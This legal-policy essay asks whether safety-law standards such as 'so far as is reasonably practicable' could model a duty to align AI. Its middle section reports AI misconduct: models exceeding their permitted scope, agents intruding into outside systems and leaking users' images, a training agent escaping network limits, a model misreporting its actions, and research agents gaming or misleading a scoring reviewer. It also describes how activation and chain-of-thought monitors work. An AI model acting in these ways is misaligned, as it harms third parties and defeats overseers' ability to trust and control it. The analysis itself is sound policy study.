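# "So far as is reasonably practicable", best available techniques and "state of the art" as models for a legal duty to align AI

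## Duties of effort and duties of result

Safety laws impose two basic kinds of obligation. A duty of result requires a particular outcome, and a person who owes it is in breach if that outcome does not occur, however much care they took. A duty of effort requires the measures set by a legal standard, and a person who takes them has complied even if harm follows. "So far as is reasonably practicable", "best available techniques" and "state of the art" are standards for duties of effort. They determine how much a factory owner or a power company has to do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies "state of the art" to artificial intelligence.

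An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers, users or society intend, even when nobody is watching it. No known method reliably aligns advanced systems, so a legislator who wants to require alignment has to decide what to demand of a company that cannot guarantee it. The older legal formulas are the obvious models, because their drafters also dealt with industries that could not guarantee safety.

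### The seller and the doctor

*The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens* traces the distinction between duties of effort and duties of result to the French jurist René Demogue, who proposed it at the beginning of the twentieth century. French lawyers call a duty of effort an *obligation de moyens*, an obligation of means.

Lando (2004), in *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts*, contrasts a seller with a doctor. A seller must deliver goods that match the contract, at the right time, and in many legal systems is liable for failing to do so regardless of fault. A doctor must treat the patient with the care and skill of the profession. A doctor who does so has performed the contract even if the patient stays ill, so the patient bears the risk that treatment fails.

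A single contract can contain both duties. Lando's example is a supplier who delivers a computer with a program meant to perform certain functions. The supplier is strictly liable for defects in the hardware but, as has long been the default for software, owes only best efforts on the program unless the contract warrants that it will perform those functions.

The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, measure best efforts by what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances, according to the text reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*. UNILEX also reports that the factors for deciding which duty a party has taken on include the risk normally involved in achieving the result and the other party's ability to influence performance. The Principles govern contracts and do not bind legislators, but these two factors are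 useful for thinking about AI. Alignment is an uncertain result, which favours a duty of effort. But the people a misaligned system might harm have no hand in its training, unlike a patient, who can follow or ignore a doctor's advice, and this favours a duty of result.

Lawyers later extended the distinction beyond contracts, according to the legal dictionary of McGill University's Paul-André Crépeau Centre of Private and Comparative Law, which adds that courts normally judge diligence by objective criteria. By that standard, a developer that honestly did its best would still breach a duty of effort if it fell short of what a prudent developer would have done.

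### "AI systems shall be aligned"

A statute with that wording would create a duty of result. An invented company, the example developer, illustrates the effect. Its model covertly disobeys instructions in 10% of test runs, and the company reduces this to 0.5% by applying the best published training. It could take one further measure, which would cost £200 million in delay and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people.

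The example developer breaches the statute whether its model covertly disobeys in 10% of runs or in 0.5%, and it could not defend itself by showing that it had trained the model well. Even at the lower rate, the model does not pursue what its developers intend, and if that rate held in ordinary use, a million tasks would include about 5,000 acts of covert disobedience.

Even a score of zero would be evidence of alignment but not proof, because the definition of alignment covers behaviour when nobody is watching, and a model that can recognise a test could behave well during it without being aligned. Nobody can yet show that they meet a duty of result. In practice, the statute would either stop developers from building advanced AI, which a legislature could do more plainly with an explicit ban, or go unenforced.

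### Who has to prove what

In a civil claim for breach of a duty of effort, the claimant ordinarily has to show that the defendant took too little care. For a duty of result, it is enough to show that the result was not achieved. According to a commentary from OHADAC, a project to harmonise business law in the Caribbean, many national laws then presume fault, and to avoid liability the defendant in practice has to prove that it took care.

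Criminal law normally puts the whole burden of proof on the prosecution, but under section 40 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a person accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In February 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move the burden back to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused on the ground that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their statutory duty (Hansard 1975).

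Regulators apply a similar presumption long before any trial. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* is a guide for staff of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the engineers' term for risk reduced as far as the law requires. Under the guide, inspectors assume that an employer should adopt a safety measure unless the employer shows why not. An employer who wants to depart from good practice, meaning measures that the regulator recognises as normally sufficient for a known hazard, must show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well.

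The burden of proof would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose the example developer releases its model without taking the £200 million measure. Under the ordinary criminal rule, a prosecutor would have to prove that the measure was reasonably practicable, even though the company holds most of the test records and cost estimates. Under a rule like section 40, the company would have to produce and defend those figures. The burden would also decide cases in which no expert can say whether a measure halves the risk, because the side that has to prove the point would lose.

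### Four formulas and what caps them

The British duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" obliges an employer to take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Court of Appeal set this test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). European environmental law requires industrial plants to use the best available techniques, which are the most effective pollution-control methods developed enough to use at bearable cost. German nuclear law makes a licence depend on the "state of science and technology", which follows the latest scientific knowledge even where engineers cannot yet build what it calls for.

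In product liability law, a producer must pay for harm from a defective product without proof of fault. The development-risks defence removes that liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge existing at the relevant time. The defence applies only after harm has occurred, so it is not itself a duty of effort, but like such a duty it limits what the law expects people to know.

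These formulas differ mainly in what caps the duty.

| What caps the duty | What the law expects | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice | What competent members of the trade ordinarily do | The doctor's duty to the patient |
| Best practice in use | The most effective method developed enough for use at bearable cost | Best available techniques |
| Best knowledge available | Whatever current science shows to be necessary, or makes discoverable | State of science and technology; development-risks defence |
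| Cost | Every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes | Reasonably practicable |

The first three rows rank standards from what most firms do to what the best scientists know. Whether a measure is reasonably practicable also depends on its cost, so a cheap measure that no competitor has adopted may qualify, while an expensive one that the most careful firms use may not. HSE tells its inspectors that a high standard does not become the legal minimum just because a few employers have chosen it. "State of the art" in the EU AI Act is harder to rank, because its level depends on the provision and the document that interprets it. The Code of Practice for the most capable models puts it beyond best practice.

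### Why legislators write duties of effort

Techniques change faster than statutes, so a law that names a device or fixes a figure remains tied to what was known when Parliament passed it. If the law refers instead to current technique, its requirements change as techniques do, without amendment.

Regulators also know less than the firms they regulate. HSE presents "reasonably practicable" as a way to set goals and leave the choice of method to the employer, who knows the plant. It acknowledges that both the employer and the inspector then have to exercise judgement, with no simple formula to follow.

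Nobody can entirely eliminate the risk of an activity without stopping it, a conclusion that HSE's guide calls uncomfortable and inescapable. The guide puts the yearly risk of a fatal accident at work in Great Britain at less than one in 100,000 per worker, which is low but still means deaths. The risk that remains after someone has taken all the required measures is the residual risk, and a duty of effort leaves it with the public. An accident therefore does not prove a breach. That is easier to accept for a single workplace accident than for the example developer's disaster, where 10,000 people might die even if the company complied in full.

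### The Alkali Acts

Nineteenth-century Britain applied both kinds of duty to the alkali industry, which made soda from salt and gave off hydrogen chloride, an acid gas that ruined crops and woodland. By the 1850s alkali works were processing some 250,000 tons of salt a year and releasing about 115,000 tons of the gas, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. The Alkali Act of 1863 imposed a duty of result by requiring every works to condense 95% of the gas.

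Parliament could impose that duty because a way to meet it already existed. In 1836 William Gossage, an alkali manufacturer, had patented a tower that condensed the gas almost completely. Pontin reports in *Nuisance Law, Regulation, and the Invention of Prototypical Pollution Abatement Technology* that by 1860 many works, perhaps most, were already condensing their emissions under the threat of lawsuits from neighbours. According to Hawes (1995), in *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890*, the manufacturers had agreed to the 95% figure before the bill reached Parliament.

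The duty also needed a way to measure compliance between inspections, because there were few inspectors and many works, and owners could release gas when no inspector was there. Alfred Fletcher, one of the first inspectors, addressed this with a sampling device that sat sealed in the flue and drew in air for days at a time. AI developers have no equivalent instrument they can rely on, because a capable model may be able to tell when someone is testing it.

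For other noxious gases, Parliament imposed a duty of effort that required owners to use the "best practicable means" of preventing their escape. A government answer in Hansard traces the phrase in national law to the Alkali Act of 1874, though the Environmental Chemistry Group dates its adoption to 1881. Robert Angus Smith, the first chief inspector, saw no point in waiting for a final technical solution. The Environmental Chemistry Group notes that adequate means often did not exist, and Smith and his inspectors expected that manufacturers would be more likely to find them if they had to keep trying. Smith and Fletcher likened the standard to an elastic band that inspectors could keep tight as knowledge grew. The *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* contained both duties, with the 95% rule in its first section and best practicable means in its second. It defined "means" to include the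 use and supervision of equipment as well as its installation.

The effort duty had a mixed record. In St Helens, a centre of the trade in Lancashire, works obeyed the 95% rule and then poured much of the condensed acid into a brook, where it reacted with sulphur waste to produce hydrogen sulphide, which people could smell up to eight miles away. Hawes found that methods of recovering the sulphur existed by the early 1870s and that manufacturers, protected by the town's dependence on their business, resisted them for years. The inspectors could not get owners to use these methods.

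Cement works posed the opposite difficulty, because no best practicable means existed for them. When Smith brought them under inspection in 1881, he therefore asked only for a power to inspect. According to Pontin, inspection was meant to help invent a best practicable means. Experiments with electrostatic precipitation, which uses an electric charge to pull dust and fumes out of flue gas, began at a lead works in 1886. The Inspectorate did not accept it as the best practicable means for cement until 1935, and in 1962 residents of Kent were still petitioning Parliament about the dust, with 13,500 signatures.

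### When no adequate method exists

Each of the four formulas assumes that an adequate method exists or soon will. "Reasonably practicable" compares a measure's cost with the risk it removes, so it needs a measure that works. The best available techniques are chosen from a set that may contain only poor ones. The German test can demand a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, and the authority can then refuse a licence. The development-risks defence protects producers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered, but covert disobedience in AI models is a defect that developers have discovered and cannot fully remove.

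That presupposition may not hold for advanced AI. The example developer has applied the best published training, and its model still disobeys in 0.5% of test runs. A duty of effort might also require the £200 million measure, but the company could then comply while half the original chance of disaster remained. Smith had time to put cement works under inspection and wait for a method because their dust did its damage gradually and visibly, but the example developer's neighbours might not get that much warning.

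## How well known methods align AI systems

A court or regulator looking for the best known method of aligning an AI system in late 2026 would find that developers combine several methods, with no proof that the combination is reliable. Training reduces misbehaviour in tests, often by a large margin. But good behaviour in tests may not carry over into ordinary use, and no method guarantees that a model is aligned. A developer could therefore prove that its training worked in tests and still know little about how the model will behave with customers.

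### Training on feedback and on written rules

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This gives the model knowledge and skill but no consistent way of behaving, so they train it further to behave as they intend. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

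In training on human feedback, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the original model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a later variant, skips the reward model and adjusts the original model directly from people's choices. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its chat model Llama 2-Chat.

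Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers often have another AI model do the judging. This is cheaper, but the model being trained may learn the judging model's mistakes. Human and AI raters both reward what looks good to them, so if a rater cannot check whether the model ran a test it reports having run, training may reward a false report as readily as a true one.

Training on written principles makes the developer's intentions more explicit. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. An AI judge then compares further pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its rules in the Model Spec, and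 OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an update to it in October 2026. Such a document would help a court establish what a model is supposed to do, but it does not guarantee that the model will do it, because its influence depends on how well the training worked.

Deliberative alignment applies the same idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The developer trains the model on examples of reasoning in which a model identifies the relevant rule and applies it to a difficult request. A judge model with access to the rules then scores the trained model's new attempts. After this training the model can recall the rules without seeing them in the request, and developers hope it will apply them to situations that no training example covered. A monitor can also read the written reasoning, known as the chain of thought.

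A model can recognise a limit on its actions and still exceed it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks before the model's public release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes concluded that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

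The chain of thought also becomes poor evidence if training shapes it. A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore advises developers to hide the chain of thought from automated graders.

### Inspecting a model's internals

A neural network turns its input into output through long series of numbers called activations. Researchers can record a model's activations when it behaves well and when it behaves badly, then train a small program, called a classifier, to distinguish the two. The classifier can then flag signs of bad behavior in new activations, even if the model's text shows none.

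OpenAI uses this technique on a large scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check activations at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

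Inspection mostly detects misbehaviour and leaves the model unchanged. A classifier recognises only patterns that resemble its examples, so it may miss a kind of deception that its builders have never seen. Some researchers also edit the model's activations directly. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the most common approach to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with a harmful request) combined safety training with an adjustment to the internal direction that governs refusals.

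### What training achieves in tests

Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how far training can reduce ten problems that researchers already know how to test for. The problems were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

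For each problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, working in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would survey the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and send the result to a separate program for scoring. The rules barred agents from using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The scoring program disqualified any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

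The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that scored 60% before training and 90% afterwards would have closed three-quarters of the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that made no progress on one test therefore had a combined score of zero, however well it did on the others.

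On all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also improved models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool that holds multi-turn conversations with a model to draw out misconduct. Improvements from optimising against a single test, however, did not generalise. A developer that reported progress on only one benchmark would therefore give a regulator weak evidence.

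The complete system reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it, achieving 23.3% and 29.4% of the possible improvement in two comparisons.

A further experiment was closer to commercial practice. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one needed only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The audit covered all ten problems but nothing else.

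The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher, so a developer would find it hard to argue that it could not afford to try such methods.

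The results are much less informative about failures that nobody has learned to measure, because without a test the agents have nothing to improve against. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not check whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers prepare models for long and difficult work. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the reported methods came from cheating. However, the reviewer ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

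### The gap between tests and use

Test results are hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested, as AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra illustrates. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra attacked targets after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds.

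AISI cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have affected the model's behaviour, as Eastern Eye notes. A model that recognises a simulation might do things it would avoid on a real network, because nobody could get hurt, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger. It might also behave better than usual, in which case the test would understate the danger. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the percentages describe the model rather than the product customers use.

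Tests can miss rare failures even if the model cannot recognise that it is being tested. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability that it completes *n* independent test runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failure-free runs, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million failure-free runs. These figures hold only if the test runs resemble ordinary use.

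Known methods often do not align AI systems well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways pre-release tests had not captured. The failures appeared when staff began using the model, and OpenAI withdrew access. The model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests before it restored limited access, but it could make this improvement only after the failures had occurred.

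Other failures affected outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists further intrusions into Australia's public health insurance system, a packaging service for the Ruby programming language and a German coding forum. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites. These incidents show that the kind of misbehaviour seen in tests also happens outside them, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

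Monitoring limits the damage only if people act on it quickly. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI had said in August that it expected its teams to pause the activity behind any serious alert they could not dismiss within 30 minutes.

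### Why no method gives a guarantee

The most telling evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to launch in October 2026 but shelved in late September after internal tests showed that it was worse aligned than its predecessor. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had authority to perform.

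OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to improve the model and ample experience of alignment training, but the result still got worse. One cause may be a conflict between goals. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a hard task. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its authority. A developer therefore cannot assume that a training method that worked for one model will work for the next.

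OpenAI does not promise alignment in its documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

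In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. OpenAI therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access, isolates them from the underlying computers and monitors what they do. It uses several protections so that one can fail without causing disaster. A leading developer's public acknowledgement that alignment training is not enough by itself matters as much to a court as any benchmark.

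The difficulty may grow as AI becomes more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed each set threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand.

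### The optimistic reading

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Training reduces all ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, the methods carry over to larger models, and AI agents can now find such methods cheaply. If the agents keep improving, alignment research could speed up along with the development of the systems it is meant to control. The GPT-6.1 Astra episode is also evidence in favour of the tests, because they detected a regression that led the company to give up a product launch.

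Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, rated the alignment risk from the company's more capable Fable 5 as very low and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. An imperfectly aligned model can still be safe to use if its failures are rare and minor or if other safeguards catch them.

Anthropic qualifies its rating, however. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the company as putting the risk at "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier and highly capable Anthropic model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, which discusses the preceding release, thezvi argues that the risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. On this view, the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low. The argument has force because a more capable model can do more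 harm at the same failure rate, but it remains a judgement, since nobody measures the two trends on a common scale.

Both readings fit the evidence from 2026, and they differ mainly over how much weight to give behaviour that tests have not covered. A court could accept the optimistic view of today's models and still find that no developer can show its next model will be aligned.

### The example developer

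In the invented example, the developer's model disobeys covertly when it acts against its instructions and hides this. Cutting the rate of covert disobedience from 10% to 0.5% of test runs closes 95% of the gap to perfect behaviour, by the measure Chen and colleagues used. Their agents closed far less of the gap on sycophancy, so the example is generous to the developer.

The 0.5% figure is an estimate. If it came from five disobedient runs in 1,000, the true rate in tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2% because of sampling error alone. The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower, depending on whether the model can recognise a test and how closely the tests resemble the work customers give it.

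The example also assumes that the £200 million measure would halve the yearly chance of disaster. A real developer would struggle to support such a precise claim, because no accepted method converts a rate of covert disobedience into a yearly chance of catastrophe. For the same reason, the example doesn't specify the starting chance, so anyone applying a legal standard to the developer has to estimate it, as they would for a real company.

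## The meaning of "so far as is reasonably practicable"

British judges worked out the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in cases about mining accidents, and in 1974 Parliament based the country's workplace safety law on the phrase. The test gives more weight to safety than to cost, but lawyers still disagree about how much more.

### The miner and the fossilised tree

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, traces the fall to a "glassy slant", a patch of slippery material, in this case a fossilised tree, that does not bind to the rock around it. The road was only 400 yards long, and the mine's owners had supported about half of it.

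The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), the duty was absolute unless the owner could prove that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that nobody could have known where the glassy slant was, so the claimant was in effect asking it to timber every road in every mine. The claimant replied that cost was no defence and that the court should not hear evidence about it. The trial judge found for the Board.

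In 1949 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. All three judges accepted that cost could be a defence but held that the Board had not proved it. Lord Justice Asquith described a calculation in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence if it shows a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The calculation must be based on what the owner knew or should have known before the accident, so a later death does not make the risk count as larger.

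Not every physically possible measure is therefore reasonably practicable. Lord Diplock explained in a case reported in 1974 that when Parliament leaves out the word "reasonably", as it sometimes does, an employer must take every physically possible step, whatever the cost.

The judges in Edwards disagreed about what the Board should have weighed. Asquith thought the comparison might cover all the Board's roads, because nobody could predict where a glassy slant would occur, but he found too little evidence to make it even for the road where Edwards died. Lord Justice Singleton considered only that road and saw no reason why the Board could not have secured the rest of it. Lord Justice Tucker also looked mainly at that road but would have listened to evidence of a national plan. The Board had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident. It could have tried to show that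 it was securing the roads in order of priority and had not yet reached this one, but it offered no such evidence.

### Must the disproportion be gross?

Asquith was the only one of the three to make gross disproportion the test. Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. Singleton would have preferred to exclude cost altogether, but he accepted Lord Atkin's judgment in Coltness Iron v Sharp (1938) as a useful guide. In that case an engineer had taken the guard off a machine to repair it, and a passing worker put his hand in the moving parts. Atkin held that the employer had a defence because the machine was exposed for only a few minutes and the "time, trouble and expense" of other protection was disproportionate, though he did not say "grossly" disproportionate.

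In 1954 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the question in a case that closely resembled Edwards. ICLR's *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954) records that the company tapped its mine roofs but did not prop them. A miner was killed by a roof fall caused by slickenside, a geological condition that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. His side argued that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable", so the company should have propped every roof. The Lords rejected the argument and the claim.

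Lord Reid held that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless taking it would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. He took into account that the danger was very rare and that propping would have been expensive, but not prohibitively so. Props would also have given only partial protection and might have made the miners feel safer than they were. Lord Keith doubted that a court could settle such a case by comparing risk and sacrifice alone.

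Elliott and Appleby, two safety lawyers, argue that there is no legal basis for requiring gross disproportion. They point out that none of the judges in Marshall used the term and that three preferred the test in Coltness. Edwards was a claim for compensation, and they think a crime should require a worse lapse than a civil wrong. They also say that requiring gross disproportion pushes companies into wasteful spending.

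Parts of this argument are weak. Elliott and Appleby suggest that the court in Edwards set a high threshold because the 1911 Act contained no qualifier and the judges had to imply one, but CASCAIDr's summary shows that section 102(8) of the Act did contain one. They also reason from the prosecution's duty to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, although section 40 of the 1974 Act reverses the burden on this point. Their claim that the courts have never settled the matter is stronger. In Baker v Quantum, a case about deafness in textile workers, Lord Mance of the UK Supreme Court called even a requirement of "substantial disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, although his decision did not depend on the point.

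The safety regulator, HSE, still applies the gross disproportion test. It gives its staff two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, whereas spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate. Gilles doubts that the wording often decides cases, because English judges weigh risks and costs by intuition rather than calculation. The dispute matters most where a measure's costs clearly exceed its benefits, but not vastly. An AI developer that skipped such a measure would be relying on a reading of the law that the regulator rejects.

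### The 1974 Act

Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees. Section 3 requires every employer to conduct its undertaking so as to avoid, so far as is reasonably practicable, exposing people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety.

A person who suffers harm cannot sue for breach of either section, because section 47 excludes civil claims. The authorities enforce the duties through notices and prosecution. Courts can impose unlimited fines and, since 2009, imprison individuals for up to two years.

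In R v Chargot (2008), a man had died under the load of a dumper truck he was driving. The House of Lords rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution had to prove exactly what they had done wrong. Sections 2 and 3 describe results that an employer must achieve or prevent, so the prosecution only has to prove that the employer failed to do so, and a worker's injury will often be enough. The burden then passes to the employer under section 40. In practice the British duty works like a duty of result until the employer proves its defence, when it becomes a duty of effort.

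Lord Hope also said in Chargot that the Act is concerned with material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones. But a prosecution can succeed without an accident. In a case against the Science Museum in London, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger. The museum's cooling towers had contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, and prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone outside had inhaled them.

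In R v Davies (2002), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that section 40 infringed the presumption of innocence, partly because an employer is well placed to explain what it did and why. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer.

### The challenge from Brussels

The European Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in Commission v United Kingdom (C-127/05), arguing that the British qualifier broke EU law. A 1989 directive obliges employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to their work. It lets member states limit employers' responsibility only for events that were unusual and unforeseeable or that no amount of care could have avoided. The Commission argued that British law limited responsibility further, because an employer could escape liability for a foreseeable and avoidable accident by showing that prevention would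 have cost too much. It added that earlier directives had contained a similar qualifier but this one did not.

The Commission lost in June 2007. It argued mainly that the directive makes employers liable regardless of fault, but the Court held that the directive imposes a duty of safety without requiring that form of liability. The Commission also failed to show that the qualifier made the duty weaker than the directive required. The Court therefore dismissed the case for lack of proof and did not endorse weighing lives against money.

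Trade unionists had hoped for a different result. ETUI-REHS's *The "reasonably practicable" clause*, which the European trade unions' research institute published three months before the ruling, criticised the British government for seeking to minimise the effect of EU directives. It also accused HSE of avoiding the conflict for political reasons. When HSE prosecuted the company HTM, it declined to rely on the directive, although this would have helped its case. The institute cited a British judge's 1955 objection to reading words into a protective statute that reduce its protection. That objection applies to reading the British qualifier into the directive, but it has less force against the 1974 Act, because Parliament wrote the qualifier itself.

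Section 18 of Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 defines "reasonably practicable" as what someone could reasonably have done at the time, taking account of how likely the risk was and how much harm it could cause. Other factors are what the person knew, or ought to have known, about the risk and the ways of reducing it, and whether suitable measures were available. Cost comes last, after the assessment of the risk and the available measures, and this includes whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". Australia kept Asquith's phrase but, unlike Britain, requires the prosecution to prove that the accused fell short.

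Because the test covers what a person ought to know, an AI developer could not defend itself by saying that it had never looked for a safety method that other laboratories had published.

### Good practice, and what to do without it

In most cases inspectors compare what an employer does with good practice rather than weighing risk against cost afresh. HSE settles what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers and others. An employer that follows good practice usually does not need to make its own calculation, because the people who established the practice have already considered risk, cost and feasibility.

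Common practice may fall short of good practice. In General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas (1952), a window cleaner fell 27 feet when a sash closed on his fingers and he lost his grip. He was standing on the sill and holding the window frame, as was usual in the trade. The House of Lords still found his employers negligent because they could have told him to test the sash and given him something to wedge it open. The claim did not rest on a statute, but Lord Reid asked which precautions were reasonably practicable. HSE likewise tells its staff that even a universal industry practice may not reduce risk far enough. An AI developer could therefore be in breach even if every rival released its models with the same safeguards.

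HSE has not recognised any method of aligning AI as good practice. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* describes its more detailed guidance as meant for unusual work where good practice is not yet established, and for work that could cause a disaster. Advanced AI arguably fits both descriptions. HSE expects an employer in that position to follow whatever good practice exists, then look for further measures and adopt them unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Common sense can often settle whether it would be, but HSE may want a formal cost-benefit analysis for a new technology with potentially serious consequences.

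HSE counts the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, along with lost productivity and temporary shutdowns, and subtracts any benefit to the employer. It ignores whether the employer can afford the measure and whether the project would remain viable. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in the sentencing case R v Howe (1998), reasoning that a small firm's workers should not face greater danger than a large firm's.

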